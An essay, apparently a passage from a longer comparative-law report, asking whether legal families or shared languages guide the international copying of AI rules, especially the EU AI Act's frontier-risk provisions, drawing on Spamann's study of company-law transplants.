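# Legal Families and Shared Language as Channels for Spreading AI Safety Rules

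## Legal families, shared languages and frontier-risk rules

Lawmakers who take up a new subject usually start by reading what other countries have enacted. In corporate law, financial regulation and data protection, a few countries have supplied much of the text that others adopted, and the adopting countries have often shared a legal ancestry or a language with the source. When a country writes an AI law, do its drafters look first to countries in the same legal family, to countries whose statutes they can read without a translator, or to neither? The answer matters most for a small part of AI law, the rules on catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Only a few jurisdictions, including the European Union, have such rules, and anyone who wants more countries to adopt them needs to know whose example lawmakers are likely to follow.

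### Common law, civil law and mixed systems

Comparative lawyers group national legal systems into families by common ancestry, and most recognize two large secular traditions, common law and civil law. Common law began in England. Its appellate judges make law by deciding particular disputes, and their decisions become precedents for later cases. Civil law descends from Roman law, which scholars in Bologna revived in the late eleventh century and universities then taught across Europe. Civil lawyers work mainly from statutes and comprehensive codes, and legal scholars play a large part in interpreting the codes. Trials tend to differ too, with opposing lawyers driving the proceedings in common-law courts and the judge usually leading the inquiry in civil-law courts.

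La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, sorted 150 countries by the origin of their commercial laws. They divided civil law into French, German and Scandinavian branches, with these results:

| Branch | Countries | Examples | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| English common law | 42 | United States, Canada, Australia, India | British settlement and conquest |
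| French civil law | 84 | Belgium, Spain, most of Latin America, much of Africa | Napoleon's armies, French colonies, choice after independence in Latin America |
| German civil law | 19 | Austria, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Conquest in parts of Europe, voluntary adoption in Japan |
| Scandinavian civil law | 5 | Sweden, Denmark, Norway | Stayed within the region |

Sorting countries into legal families involves judgment calls. Italy received Napoleon's code and later came under German influence, and La Porta and colleagues mention it under both the French and German headings. Their earlier work often put former Soviet bloc countries in a separate socialist family, but in 2008 they moved those countries into the French and German families. They concede that common-law parliaments legislate a great deal and civil-law judges interpret a great deal. But they argue that statutes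 still reflect a country's legal origin, since common-law legislators often write loosely and expect courts to fill in the detail. AI laws are statutes, so this difference might still be visible in them.

Some legal systems draw on more than one family. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, reserves the term "mixed legal system" for places where English or American law has permeated an existing civil-law system. His examples are South Africa, Scotland, Louisiana, Quebec, Puerto Rico, the Philippines and Israel. Their private law, such as contract and property law, is often civilian, while their constitutions, public law and courts tend to follow the Anglo-American model. Most AI statutes are regulatory law, so a mixed system may well handle them under its common-law traditions.

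Other lists use "mixed" more broadly. JuriGlobe's *Alphabetical Index of Political Entities, Corresponding Populations and Legal Systems*, compiled at the University of Ottawa, counts customary and Muslim law as components, so it classes India, Japan and South Korea as mixed too. La Porta and colleagues, by contrast, class South Africa simply as a common-law country. A statistical finding about legal families can therefore depend on which list the researcher used. For AI law, Graziadei's narrower usage is probably the better guide, because states that recognize religious and customary law alongside their codes mostly do so for marriage, inheritance and similar matters.

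### How empire spread both law and language

In 1921 the British Empire covered almost a third of the world's land and about a quarter of its people. Settlers took the common law with them to territories they treated as unoccupied, such as Australia. In colonies gained by conquest or cession, officials generally left existing law in force unless they found it repugnant, so English law arrived there more slowly. After 1857 the Crown spent some fifty years codifying Indian law along English lines, in acts covering contracts, sales, partnerships and court procedure. Independent India did not repeal those acts wholesale.

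French law first spread with Napoleon's armies. The Netherlands, Belgium and parts of Germany all received the civil code of 1804, and in Poland the authorities enacted it in French, without a translation. The code outlasted the conquest, and Graziadei describes the Dutch code of 1838 and the Italian code of 1865 as more or less translations of it. French colonizers then took it to Africa, Indochina and the Caribbean. In Latin America, by contrast, the new republics chose French law after throwing off Spain and Portugal. La Porta and colleagues attribute this partly to the new military leaders' admiration for Bonaparte, partly to language, and partly to Napoleonic influence on the Spanish and Portuguese codes. Graziadei adds that when most of these countries became independent, the French code was practically the only model available.

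The same empires brought the courts and the schools, so law and language largely spread together. A language bloc is a set of countries whose lawyers and legislators work in the same language, whatever their legal family. Official status alone is a poor guide to membership because many official languages are rarely used in legal work. JuriGlobe therefore counts only the languages that legislators and courts use substantially, about a hundred worldwide.

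Legal family and language overlap most in the common-law world, where English is nearly always a working language of the law. They overlap much less elsewhere. Legislators in the French branch work in French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Dutch, and Japanese and Korean lawyers share a legal ancestry with Germans and Austrians but no language. Only a minority of countries share a legal family without a language, or a language without a legal family, but comparing those countries is how we can tell which of the two matters.

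### Legal transplants and policy diffusion

A legal transplant is a rule or statute that lawmakers adopt from another legal system. Alan Watson popularized the term in his 1974 book *Legal Transplants*. Alternatives include "reception," "transfer" and "circulation of legal models," and Graziadei considers the surgical metaphor a poor fit for a process that is often gradual. Some scholars, most prominently Pierre Legrand, have disputed whether law can be transplanted at all, but that dispute is largely about whether a rule keeps its meaning abroad, not whether legislators copy foreign rules.

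Legal rules sometimes spread from one legal family to another. In nineteenth-century South Australia, an English-speaking, common-law colony, Robert Torrens campaigned for a register of land titles. He claimed the idea as his own, but he had taken up a project by Ulrich Hübbe, a German immigrant who had modeled it on practice in the Hanseatic cities. Other places adopted the system under Torrens's name, and French colonizers introduced versions of it in Tunisia, Madagascar and Morocco, although France itself registered land quite differently.

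The legal theorist William Twining learned a similar lesson from his own teaching. In Khartoum in the late 1950s, he showed first-year students a world map that placed almost every country in one of two legal families. He later judged the map primitive because it exaggerated the divide between common and civil law, neglected hybrid systems, and was tied to a naive picture in which country A imports a code from country B on a certain date and keeps it unchanged. His counterexample is the UK's Human Rights Act of 1998, which drew on human-rights theory, international law, several national laws and the ideas of one British draftsman, and followed half a century of practice in Strasbourg.

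Political scientists study how policy decisions spread, as well as texts. Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice of a policy makes other governments more likely to choose it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the spread of economic and political liberalism, define it as policy choice "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries." A legislature that decides to regulate AI because its neighbors have can be part of this process even if it drafts its own bill and copies none of their text.

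Researchers usually give four mechanisms:

- **Learning:** a government adopts a policy because results elsewhere suggest that it works, as a child avoids a hot burner after watching someone else touch it.
- **Imitation:** a government copies another because of who that other is, whatever the results, as a child jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.
- **Competition:** a government follows a rival so as not to lose business, as when one country cuts its corporate tax and others cut theirs to keep investors.
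- **Pressure:** a stronger government makes refusal expensive, as when Washington threatened to withhold highway money from states that kept a low drinking age.

The examples of the burner, the garage roof and the highway money come from Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, who also showed that researchers can tell the mechanisms apart. They studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, with a separate measure for each mechanism. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a restriction, imitation by whether the nearest larger city had, and pressure by whether state law already covered the matter or forbade local rules. They found signs of all four mechanisms. Imitation wore off sooner than the others, and small cities were more prone to it than large ones. Their measure of learning is indirect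 because it captures the chance to learn, not whether anyone studied the results.

A shared language could help rules spread through more than one of these mechanisms. Simmons and colleagues list language, history and religion among the ties that lead governments to see each other as peers and so to imitate each other. They also note that policymakers learn through their existing communication networks.

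### Frontier-risk provisions and the EU AI Act

A frontier-risk provision is a binding rule that makes developers of the most capable AI models assess, reduce, disclose or report risks of severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. It applies to the model itself, before anyone knows all its uses, and binds a small number of developers, most of them in the United States and China. Most provisions in AI laws instead cover particular uses or pieces of content. A rule on hiring tools, for example, binds the software vendor and the employer in order to protect applicants from unfair rejection, and a deepfake rule requires a label on a piece of content. Every country has people whom rules like these would bind.

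To identify those developers, lawmakers often use a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 chips running at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each would reach in a little under twelve days. Compute is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so the set of models that a fixed threshold covers changes over time.

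The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Providers may sell high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, if they meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, such as the marking of deepfakes, and the Act largely leaves the rest unregulated.

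A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those that underlie chatbots. All providers of these models have documentation duties. The Act's frontier-risk provisions are the extra duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", who must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training passes the compute threshold, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below it.

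The two parts of the Act now follow different timetables. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act, after industry and member states complained that the technical standards needed to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law firm VdA notes that providers' duty to mark AI-generated content was also postponed, to 2 December 2026. The National Law Review reports that the systemic-risk duties kept their original dates. A country that copies the Act can thus adopt one part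 without the other, and a count of "countries with an EU-style AI law" would not show which part each country had adopted.

### What would show a channel

Similar laws in related countries prove little by themselves. In 1889, commenting on a paper that compared marriage customs across many peoples, Francis Galton pointed out that some of them might have taken their customs from a common source, so apparently separate cases could be copies of one original. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, traces the study of interdependence back to that remark and insists on distinguishing diffusion, which is a process, from the similarity it may or may not produce. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing copying where none took place. Two parliaments may pass similar AI laws in the same year because the same chatbots reached both countries. Simmons and colleagues therefore start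 by assuming that governments chose independently, and reject that assumption only if the evidence contradicts it.

Evidence for a legal-family channel would be borrowing that follows legal ancestry where language cannot explain it. An example would be Japanese and Korean drafters taking structure or wording from German law more often than from American or British law, with trade and other ties held equal. Evidence for a language channel would come from countries that share a language but belong to different legal families. JuriGlobe lists Rwanda's law as a blend of civil and customary law, but English is one of the country's official languages. A Rwandan AI bill modeled on a Kenyan or British text would therefore suggest a language channel, although geography could also explain borrowing from nearby Kenya. Ghanaian borrowing from Britain would not help distinguish the two channels, because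 either could explain it.

The evidence would favor neither channel if drafters in every legal family and language took the same provisions from one source, or if adoption followed trade or the presence of AI companies. Copying from the EU is weak evidence for either channel, because the EU publishes its laws in 24 languages and its members include common-law Ireland as well as every branch of civil law. A Mexican drafter can read the AI Act in Spanish and a Brazilian one in Portuguese. Copying would be stronger evidence if the drafters took the text from a neighbor or former colonial power that had already adapted it.

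The best evidence that one country borrowed a rule from another is direct, such as an explanatory memorandum that names a foreign model or peculiar wording that two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen independently. Holger Spamann, a legal scholar, traced corporate and securities law in this way. Statistics across many countries can add to this evidence when enough countries have adopted a rule. Too few have adopted frontier-risk provisions for that, so the evidence for those has to come mostly from drafting records and wording.

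## Why rules might follow legal families or languages

Two countries in the same legal family can end up with similar AI laws even if neither country's drafters have read the other's law. Their lawmakers may share an old way of thinking about what a state should do when a market or a technology causes harm. La Porta and colleagues take this view, which they call Legal Origins Theory. A simpler, competing explanation is that members of a family copy from the same few countries.

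### A shared style of control

Every state has to control private disorder, such as fraud or unsafe goods, and abuse of power by its own officials. These goals conflict because officials with enough power to suppress disorder also have more opportunity to abuse it. In La Porta and colleagues' account, English lawmakers came to worry more about official abuse and French lawmakers more about disorder. Some historians trace this difference to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when England was peaceful enough to leave disputes to local juries, while the French crown needed a centralized judiciary that powerful nobles could not bully. Others stress the English and French revolutions. On either account, common-law governments usually try to support markets and leave disputes to the courts, while civil-law governments are more willing to restrict markets or replace them with state commands.

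Colonial powers exported this style together with their statutes. The statutes have changed a great deal since then, but La Porta and colleagues argue that the style has lasted because lawyers, judges and politicians learn the same broad ideas as their predecessors, in courts and law schools that are slow to change. Court procedure is an example. Between 1950 and 2000, the common-law average on an index of procedural formality fell by about a tenth while the civil-law average rose by about a tenth, so the families did not converge.

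The theory's implications for AI come from how it treats new fields of law. Labor law and securities law developed largely in the twentieth century, long after most colonial transplants, yet La Porta and colleagues find that countries in different legal families wrote them differently. They also point to the financial crises of the 1920s and 1930s, after which the Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Swedish governments let the state direct capital in place of the stock market, while Britain, Canada and the United States strengthened shareholders' rights. This seven-country comparison illustrates the theory but is not much of a test. The legal scholar Mark Roe attributes such contrasts to the wars that devastated much of the civil-law world in the twentieth century.

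Applied to AI, the theory suggests that common-law countries would rely on disclosure, contracts and lawsuits after harm occurs. Civil-law countries would require checks before a product goes on sale and put an agency in charge of them. Each group would do so even if its drafters had read no foreign law.

The prediction is weaker for catastrophic risk. La Porta and colleagues accept that all countries turn to planning in wartime and add state control in response to major threats such as terrorism. If lawmakers see frontier AI as such a threat, a common-law country might adopt rules as interventionist as any other country's. The theory could accommodate that outcome, but it would then predict little about frontier-risk provisions in particular.

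### Copying from the family's core countries

Spamann (2009), in *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, explains the same pattern without assuming a deep difference between common and civil law. He argues that lawyers in most of the world take their models from a few core countries in Western Europe and North America, mostly those in their own legal family. If Britain and France regulate companies differently for reasons specific to each country, their former colonies will differ too.

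He compares legislative drafting with drafting a contract. Lawyers start a contract from the last similar deal because starting from scratch would be too risky. Drafters of statutes cannot foresee what each clause will do, so they draw on experience they lack by adapting an existing statute. Some of the original text survives even where they would never have written it themselves, and they tend to miss whatever the original drafters missed.

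Several things could keep this copying within a family. Many senior lawyers studied in a core country and know its law best. Legal concepts from the same family already fit, and the Italian comparatist Rodolfo Sacco thought that a legal system could not borrow elements expressed in terms foreign to its own doctrine. Trading partners may also prefer a statute that they recognize. In 2002 a Singaporean committee on company law wanted to follow one of the "two globally recognisable common law models." It rejected Delaware's, partly because Singapore had no equivalent of the US securities regulator, class actions or contingency fees. Singapore and Delaware are both common-law jurisdictions, so sharing a legal family did not guarantee that Singapore had the institutions that Delaware's model relied on.

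Sociologists add that imitation of peers is most likely when nobody is sure what works. This uncertainty is high in AI regulation, and higher still for rules against catastrophic harm, because no one can yet point to a catastrophe that such rules have prevented.

Spamann's best argument against the structural theory concerns worker representation on company boards. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia adopted it while they were trying to move away from communism. India did not, despite decades of socialist ambition. This is the opposite of what national values would suggest, but it makes sense if Central European lawyers looked to Germany, which has such a rule, and Indian lawyers looked to England, which does not.

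For AI, the copying theory depends on whether a core country has rules to copy. French lawyers work under the EU AI Act, so drafters in Senegal or Ivory Coast who look to France will find a complete statute. Drafters in Ghana or Kenya who look to the United States will find much less. *Legal Cultures and Strategies for Implementing Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (Karpiuk-Wawryszuk and Kasprowicz, 2025) describes American federal AI policy up to 2024 as fragments scattered over many laws and agency guidelines. When the usual source country has no statute, drafters might wait, write their own, or copy from the other legal family, and Spamann's theory does not predict which.

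The theory also has limits that affect how to test it. Spamann applies it to receiving countries, because core countries often borrow from each other across family lines. He also expects family ties to be weakest at the periphery of a legal family. The East Asian countries that Western powers never colonized now take mainly American models in company law, despite their German-derived codes. If Korean drafters ignored Germany when writing an AI law, that would count against ancestry as a general explanation but would fit Spamann's expectations.

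### Language on its own

A shared language could help rules spread even between countries with nothing else in common. Drafters who can read a foreign statute in the original save the cost of a translation. They can also read the guidance, court decisions and criticism that show how the statute works in practice, and call the officials who wrote it. Chinese lawmakers drew on the company laws of Taiwan, France, Germany and Japan for their Companies Act of 1993. According to *Legal Origins* (Siems, 2006), they paid closest attention to Taiwan's because of the shared language.

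On this theory, the EU's official languages should affect where the AI Act spreads. Arabic is not one of them, so Egyptian or Jordanian drafters would have to work from the English or French version, or from another Arab country's law. Rules written in English should spread the furthest. Spamann noticed that in company law only common-law materials seemed able to spread to other legal families, and he linked this to English being the world's common language.

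Translation costs too little to explain much by itself. Spamann argues that if economists are even roughly right about what countries gain from better company law, the gains would cover the cost of translation many times over. He thinks the larger obstacle is the burden on individual lawyers. The whole country benefits from a better statute, but each lawyer has to spend years learning the system behind it, and one who trains in the other tradition may not find a responsible job at home. This obstacle is probably lower for AI law, which is too new to have an established generation of lawyers. Lawyers in common-law countries can already earn money by knowing the EU Act, as the American firm Cooley's client notes on it suggest.

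Machine translation removes much of the remaining work of translating foreign laws. A drafter in Cairo or Jakarta can now get a readable version of a foreign act, its annexes and hundreds of pages of guidance in minutes. Translation does not supply a legal education, a contact at the foreign ministry or, unless someone knows to look for them, the court decisions that define a phrase such as "reasonable care". If translation was the obstacle, language should restrict borrowing less in AI laws than it did in the company laws of the last century. If the old pattern persists, schooling and personal contacts are the likelier cause. Chatbots may also bias borrowing, because a drafter who asks one for a model clause may get a version of the statute discussed most in its training data, which for AI is probably the EU's.

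### The pull of the European market

Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect has no role for legal families or languages. It starts from companies that choose to follow EU rules even in countries with looser ones. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions that Bradford's argument requires:

1. **Market size:** the EU market is large enough that companies want to sell there.
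2. **Regulatory capacity:** the EU has the expertise and authority to write rules and enforce them.
3. **Stringency:** EU rules are strict enough that a company which meets them will usually satisfy other countries' rules too.
4. **Inelastic demand:** regulation does not greatly change how much of the product people buy.
5. **Indivisibility:** a company cannot easily make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

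When all five conditions hold, companies apply the EU rule everywhere, which is the de facto effect. The de jure effect follows when those companies lobby other governments to adopt similar rules, because local rivals that never sell in Europe would otherwise have lower costs. The theory therefore predicts that EU-style rules will spread wherever companies trade heavily with Europe, in both common-law and civil-law countries.

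Almada doubts that the AI Act will spread as far as the EU's data-protection law did. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so its rules may not be the strictest available, which would undermine the third condition. Many governments lack the expertise to run a system like the EU's for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Companies may lobby against EU rules if they find them burdensome or can build separate products. Some legislators may deliberately avoid the EU model because they want a homegrown one or prefer another ally's. But Almada also cites work by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who suggest that the five conditions do hold in some AI markets.

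The fifth condition applies differently to frontier models than to most AI products. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and is unlikely to train another for Europe, so any risk it removes in training is gone for users everywhere. But the developer can still treat Europe differently in other ways. It can file its incident reports only in Brussels, add some safeguards only for European users, or delay its European release. The theory therefore predicts a partial de facto effect.

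Bradford's mechanism predicts hardly any de jure effect for frontier-risk provisions outside the few countries that have frontier developers. A software company in Nairobi that exports hiring tools to Europe might want Kenya to adopt matching rules. No Kenyan company has a similar reason to ask for rules on models above the EU's compute threshold, because none trains such models. If Kenya adopted those rules anyway, Bradford's mechanism would not be the explanation.

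### Doubts about families and about transplants

Some comparative lawyers think the question relies on an outdated classification of legal systems. In the 1990s James Gordley called the distinction between common and civil law obsolete, and Hein Kötz asked whether it was time to say goodbye to legal families. On this view, traditional markers, such as whether law is made by judges or set out in codes, or how much Roman law influenced it, no longer separate common law from civil law to any important extent.

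Siems objects to how countries are sorted into legal families. He judged that about 80% of the 129 countries on a list economists had used to study creditors' rights had no clear family. The list puts Latvia in the German family with Taiwan, and Lithuania in the French family with Syria. When Siems taught students from the Baltic states, their accounts of their own legal systems did not divide that way. The differences he noticed were between EU members and other countries, Eastern and Western Europe, and the Baltic states and everyone else. For AI, EU membership is a sharper dividing line than legal family, since the same AI Act binds Latvia and Lithuania. If Siems is right, regional bodies and recent history should predict AI laws better than legal families do.

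Spamann argues that the division into legal families can still influence lawyers who believe in it, even if it is outdated. Lawyers learn as students that they belong to one family, and often that the other is inferior, and they choose their models accordingly. This copying within families could continue, and keep the families distinct, even after the original differences had faded.

Other sceptics ask whether copying achieves anything. Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that most of a society's laws come from elsewhere, and that lawyers borrow rules between very different societies without much trouble. Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) that only the words can move. As Foljanty (2015) summarizes his position, a rule gets its meaning from the culture, history and ways of thinking around it, so the same text in a new country is different law. Watson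 answered that he had never claimed a rule stays the same after it moves, and he suspected that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses.

I think Watson was right about that, but the dispute still matters for AI because some parts of an AI law depend much more on their surroundings than others. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same in Tokyo as in Brussels, but the meaning of terms such as "acceptable risk" or "serious incident" depends on the officials and judges who apply them. A frontier-risk provision that relies on measurable quantities and named documents should therefore keep more of its meaning when another country copies it than one that relies on broad standards.

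Karpiuk-Wawryszuk and Kasprowicz apply Legrand's view to AI. They expect common-law countries, which rely on precedent, to adapt more flexibly as the technology changes, and civil-law countries to seek a comprehensive framework. They warn that the EU's approach may not work well in other legal cultures. But they compare only the United States, China and the EU, which differ in many ways besides legal culture. American reluctance to regulate could come from common-law habits or from a wish to protect the country's lead in AI, which they also describe, and three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

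### Company law or product safety?

Most of the theory about legal families comes from company and securities law, so its relevance to AI law depends on how closely AI law resembles those fields. Lawyers draft company law, judges work out the details, and many of its concepts, such as a director's duties to shareholders, have long histories within one family. A drafter who borrows from another family has to import those concepts too or find local substitutes.

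Product-safety law depends less on inherited concepts. It requires manufacturers to test products, keep records and meet technical standards, which engineers write, often in international bodies. The AI Act borrows its structure from this field. Almada describes the Act as product-safety regulation that also aims to protect fundamental rights. The Act's basic categories, such as the AI system and the general-purpose model, are new to every legal system, so a common-law country would have no more trouble defining them than a civil-law one. The EU took its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, an international organization of mostly rich countries. Two laws can therefore share that definition even if neither drafter has read the other's text.

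If AI law is mainly product-safety law, the obstacles to copying it are shortages of testers, regulators and standards bodies, which are tied more closely to wealth than to legal family. Legal family should matter most for the other parts of the law, such as who may sue, what a court can award, and how much discretion an agency has.

Some frontier-risk provisions, such as the duty to evaluate a model before release, resemble product safety law. Others, such as the duties to disclose risks and report incidents, are closer to securities law, which requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong. La Porta and colleagues would expect common-law countries to prefer disclosure and civil-law countries to prefer evaluation under an agency's supervision. An engineer designing the rules from scratch might want both in any country.

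### What each theory predicts

More than one of these theories could be true, and the structural and copying theories are hard to tell apart because both predict that AI laws will differ between families. Spamann warns that the problem is worst when an outside event prompts countries to legislate and the family affects only the form of the law. In the early 1990s, countries as different as Ecuador, Ghana, Australia and Germany all adopted insider-trading laws at about the same time. The dates of AI laws may be just as unhelpful for telling the theories apart, so their wording and the drafters' own records are better evidence.

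| Theory | General AI laws | Frontier-risk provisions | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structural:** families control markets differently | Common-law countries favor disclosure and lawsuits; civil-law countries favor checks before sale | Same split, but weaker if lawmakers see a threat to public order | No difference in design between families, or a difference that copying fully explains |
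| **Copying within families:** lawyers use familiar models | Receiving countries reuse text from core countries in their own family | Same, but only where a core country has such a provision | Receiving countries copy mostly from another family although their own has a suitable text |
| **Language:** readable texts cost less to use | Borrowing follows working languages, even across families | Same, with English texts reaching furthest | Borrowing ignores language, including before machine translation |
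| **Brussels effect:** companies carry EU rules abroad | EU-style rules spread across families to countries that trade heavily with Europe | Developers apply some EU rules everywhere; few other countries legislate | Companies make separate products for Europe, or EU-style laws do not follow trade |
| **Obsolete families:** the old map no longer matters | Region, EU ties and recent history predict the law better than ancestry does | No difference between families | Family still predicts borrowing after allowing for language, region and trade |
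| **Legrand:** meaning does not move | Identical words produce different practice | Broad standards change most | Regulators and courts apply copied rules much as the source country does |
| **Watson:** rules move easily | Frequent borrowing, even between very different societies | Provisions spread to countries with no frontier developers | Countries mostly write their own rules, or copy only from similar societies |

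## Corporate and securities law: who copied whom

If the copying theory is right, lawmakers outside the core countries should borrow mostly from the core of their own legal family. Spamann checked this for company and securities law by looking for signs of borrowing in statutes, committee reports and textbooks. He covered 32 jurisdictions in the second half of the twentieth century, when most of them were already independent. Colonial rule explains how these places got their first company laws, but not why their lawmakers kept copying after independence.

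### What Spamann searched

Nine of the 32 jurisdictions belong to the common-law family: Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, India, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Kenya and Nigeria. The other 23 belong to the French family: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Venezuela, Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia and the sixteen members of OHADA, an organization that writes uniform business laws for mostly French-speaking African states.

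Spamann chose larger jurisdictions mainly because they publish more law books. Larger countries are also more likely to write their own laws, so this choice probably understates copying. He left out mixed legal systems and countries that Western powers never colonized, such as Japan. A country that chose its own legal family, which most colonies could not do, may have picked one whose laws it already liked, so its later copying from that family would prove little.

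He also included only countries where lawyers still work in a Western European language, which excluded many countries that share a legal family with a core country but not a language. All nine common-law jurisdictions use English in legal work, so his results for them cannot show whether family or language guided the drafters.

For each statute, he looked for foreign advisers, references to foreign models in the drafting record, and copied passages. For each textbook, he checked where the cited cases and articles came from and, when possible, where the authors had studied. He did not measure the overlap between statutes by computer, because a 1% difference in wording can reverse what a copied law does. For comparison, he checked leading textbooks from the United States, France and Germany, which contained no references to foreign law.

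### Commonwealth countries copied each other

In the common-law group, Spamann found essentially no use of civil-law material. One Indian author wrote in his preface that he had discussed the company laws of Japan, Germany and France, but Spamann could not find any such discussion in the main text. He did find material from other Commonwealth countries everywhere. In Irish textbooks, at most a third of the cases were Irish, and most of the rest were English. Authors in Kenya and Malaysia cited more foreign than domestic cases, even among those decided after independence. India was the exception, with mostly domestic cases.

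Kenya's Companies Act of 1962 was largely a word-for-word copy of the British act of 1948. Singapore's act of 1967 was identical to Malaysia's of 1965, which came from the Australian state of Victoria's act of 1961. Victoria's act came in turn from the British act of 1948. When Singapore later copied Australian securities law, its drafters forgot to correct a cross-reference that pointed to the wrong paragraph.

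Copied wording can show which version of a law the drafters used. The British act of 1948 let shareholders go to court over "oppressive" conduct by the people running a company. In 1962 a British committee's report proposed covering "unfairly prejudicial" conduct as well. India, Ireland and Kenya, which copied the act before the report or just after it, had the older wording, while Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Australia had the newer wording. Hong Kong adopted the newer wording in 1978, two years before Britain did.

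Nigeria departed from both versions in 1990 and listed the forbidden conduct in detail. Its law reform commission had studied company laws from Britain, Canada, India, Ghana and the Caribbean, all within its legal family and language. But it gave a practical reason for changing the text, explaining that the English sources needed to interpret the old wording were becoming hard to get in Nigeria. Copied wording is less useful to lawyers who cannot get the cases and books that explain it.

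Britain was not always the model. New Zealand's act of 1993 drew on Ontario's law and an American model act, and two Canadians led Hong Kong's review of its companies law in the 1990s. Singapore, however, stayed with the British model. The committee that rejected Delaware's model in 2002 recommended adopting the next British companies act before Britain had finished drafting it, with some changes, notably the removal of EU influences. Countries that copied British law therefore did not automatically take on its EU rules, even while Britain was an EU member.

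### French-speaking Africa and Latin America

The former French colonies south of the Sahara that passed new company laws after independence went on copying French reforms. OHADA's members have adopted their commercial laws together since 1993, and their uniform company law of 1997 closely followed the French statute. In Morocco, even textbooks written in Arabic cited mostly French sources and no other Western ones. The evidence for Tunisia is thinner because Spamann could obtain only two law-review articles.

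The figure of 32 also overstates the number of separate cases because it includes the OHADA countries. One joint decision gave all sixteen the same company law, so they are closer to one case than to sixteen. That leaves about 17 separate cases, or fewer if Singapore and Malaysia count as one.

Latin American lawyers drew on a wider range of sources. When Argentine drafters discussed a new company law in 1968, they compared German, Italian, French and Spanish rules with those of neighboring countries, and mentioned British or American law only once or twice. The standard Venezuelan textbook, whose author had chaired a commission on a new company law, cited almost only foreign works, mostly Argentine, French, Italian and Spanish. But Mexico copied its 1953 securities law from the United States, and lawyers generally see American features in the company laws of Brazil (1976), Chile (1981) and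 Colombia (1995).

Colombia is an example of how a change in lawyers' education affects legislation. The main drafter of its 1995 law had a master's degree from Miami, and his textbook cited as many American sources as foreign civil-law ones. His predecessor as the government's company-law drafter cited European works and no American ones. Spamann suggests that such changes reach legislation late because governments usually have older lawyers draft statutes.

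Latin America offers some of the study's best evidence on language. Many of the foreign works that lawyers there cited were in Spanish, but Argentine and Venezuelan lawyers also used French and Italian works, which suggests that legal family mattered even without a shared language. However, Spanish speakers can learn to read French or Italian fairly easily, and Chilean authors used German textbooks only in translation. Copying between neighbors was common, but legal family, language and geography could each explain it equally well.

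Spamann found that countries outside his main sample, in East Asia and elsewhere, copied less consistently from their own legal family. In the formerly socialist countries, the choice of model often depended on which foreign adviser happened to be there.

### Aid agencies, students and trade

Spamann then looked at how legal models could spread. The most direct route was legal aid. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law, the main channel for British legal aid, had helped 27 countries in five years, 20 of them common-law. Of the other seven, only Indonesia had no special circumstances. A French school for judges trained about 3,000 foreign judges a year, nearly all from civil-law countries. German and Dutch agencies worked mostly in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Only the United States worked widely across legal families, and outside the formerly socialist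 countries its projects mostly dealt with the rule of law, not business law.

Even well-meaning advisers may recommend their home country's law because they know it best. French consultants put a requirement for notaries into the company law of Laos, which had no notaries. American lawyers proposed US-style securities regulation to Mongolia, which had no stock exchange.

The Commonwealth also had its own ways of spreading law. Its Secretariat writes model statutes, and judges and senior lawyers from member countries meet regularly. Many members also kept a court in London, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, as their final court of appeal long after independence. These ties may explain why Commonwealth lawyers used British law more than American law, although they share a language and a legal family with both countries.

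Student migration is the channel with the most detailed figures. Spamann used UNESCO data for 2001 to 2005 on foreign students in ten popular host countries, covering 2,030 pairs of home and host countries. After he adjusted for each host's general popularity, about 3.3 times as many students went to a country in their own legal family as to one outside it. Most of this difference came from colonial ties, as a former colonizer attracted about 25 times as many students from its old colonies as other hosts did. After he also adjusted for colonial ties, the ratio for sharing a legal family fell to about 1.4.

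These figures cover students of every subject, because UNESCO did not count law students separately. Spamann thinks the effect would be larger for law, since an engineer can use a foreign degree at home more easily than a lawyer can. But he did not include language in the calculation. A Kenyan who studies in Australia shares both a legal family and a language with the host country, so the remaining factor of 1.4 could be partly or wholly due to language.

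He relied on economists' earlier finding that countries with the same legal origin trade and invest more with each other, beyond what colonial ties explain. Trade may encourage copying, but it could also be partly a result of copying, if similar laws make trade easier.

### The limits of the study

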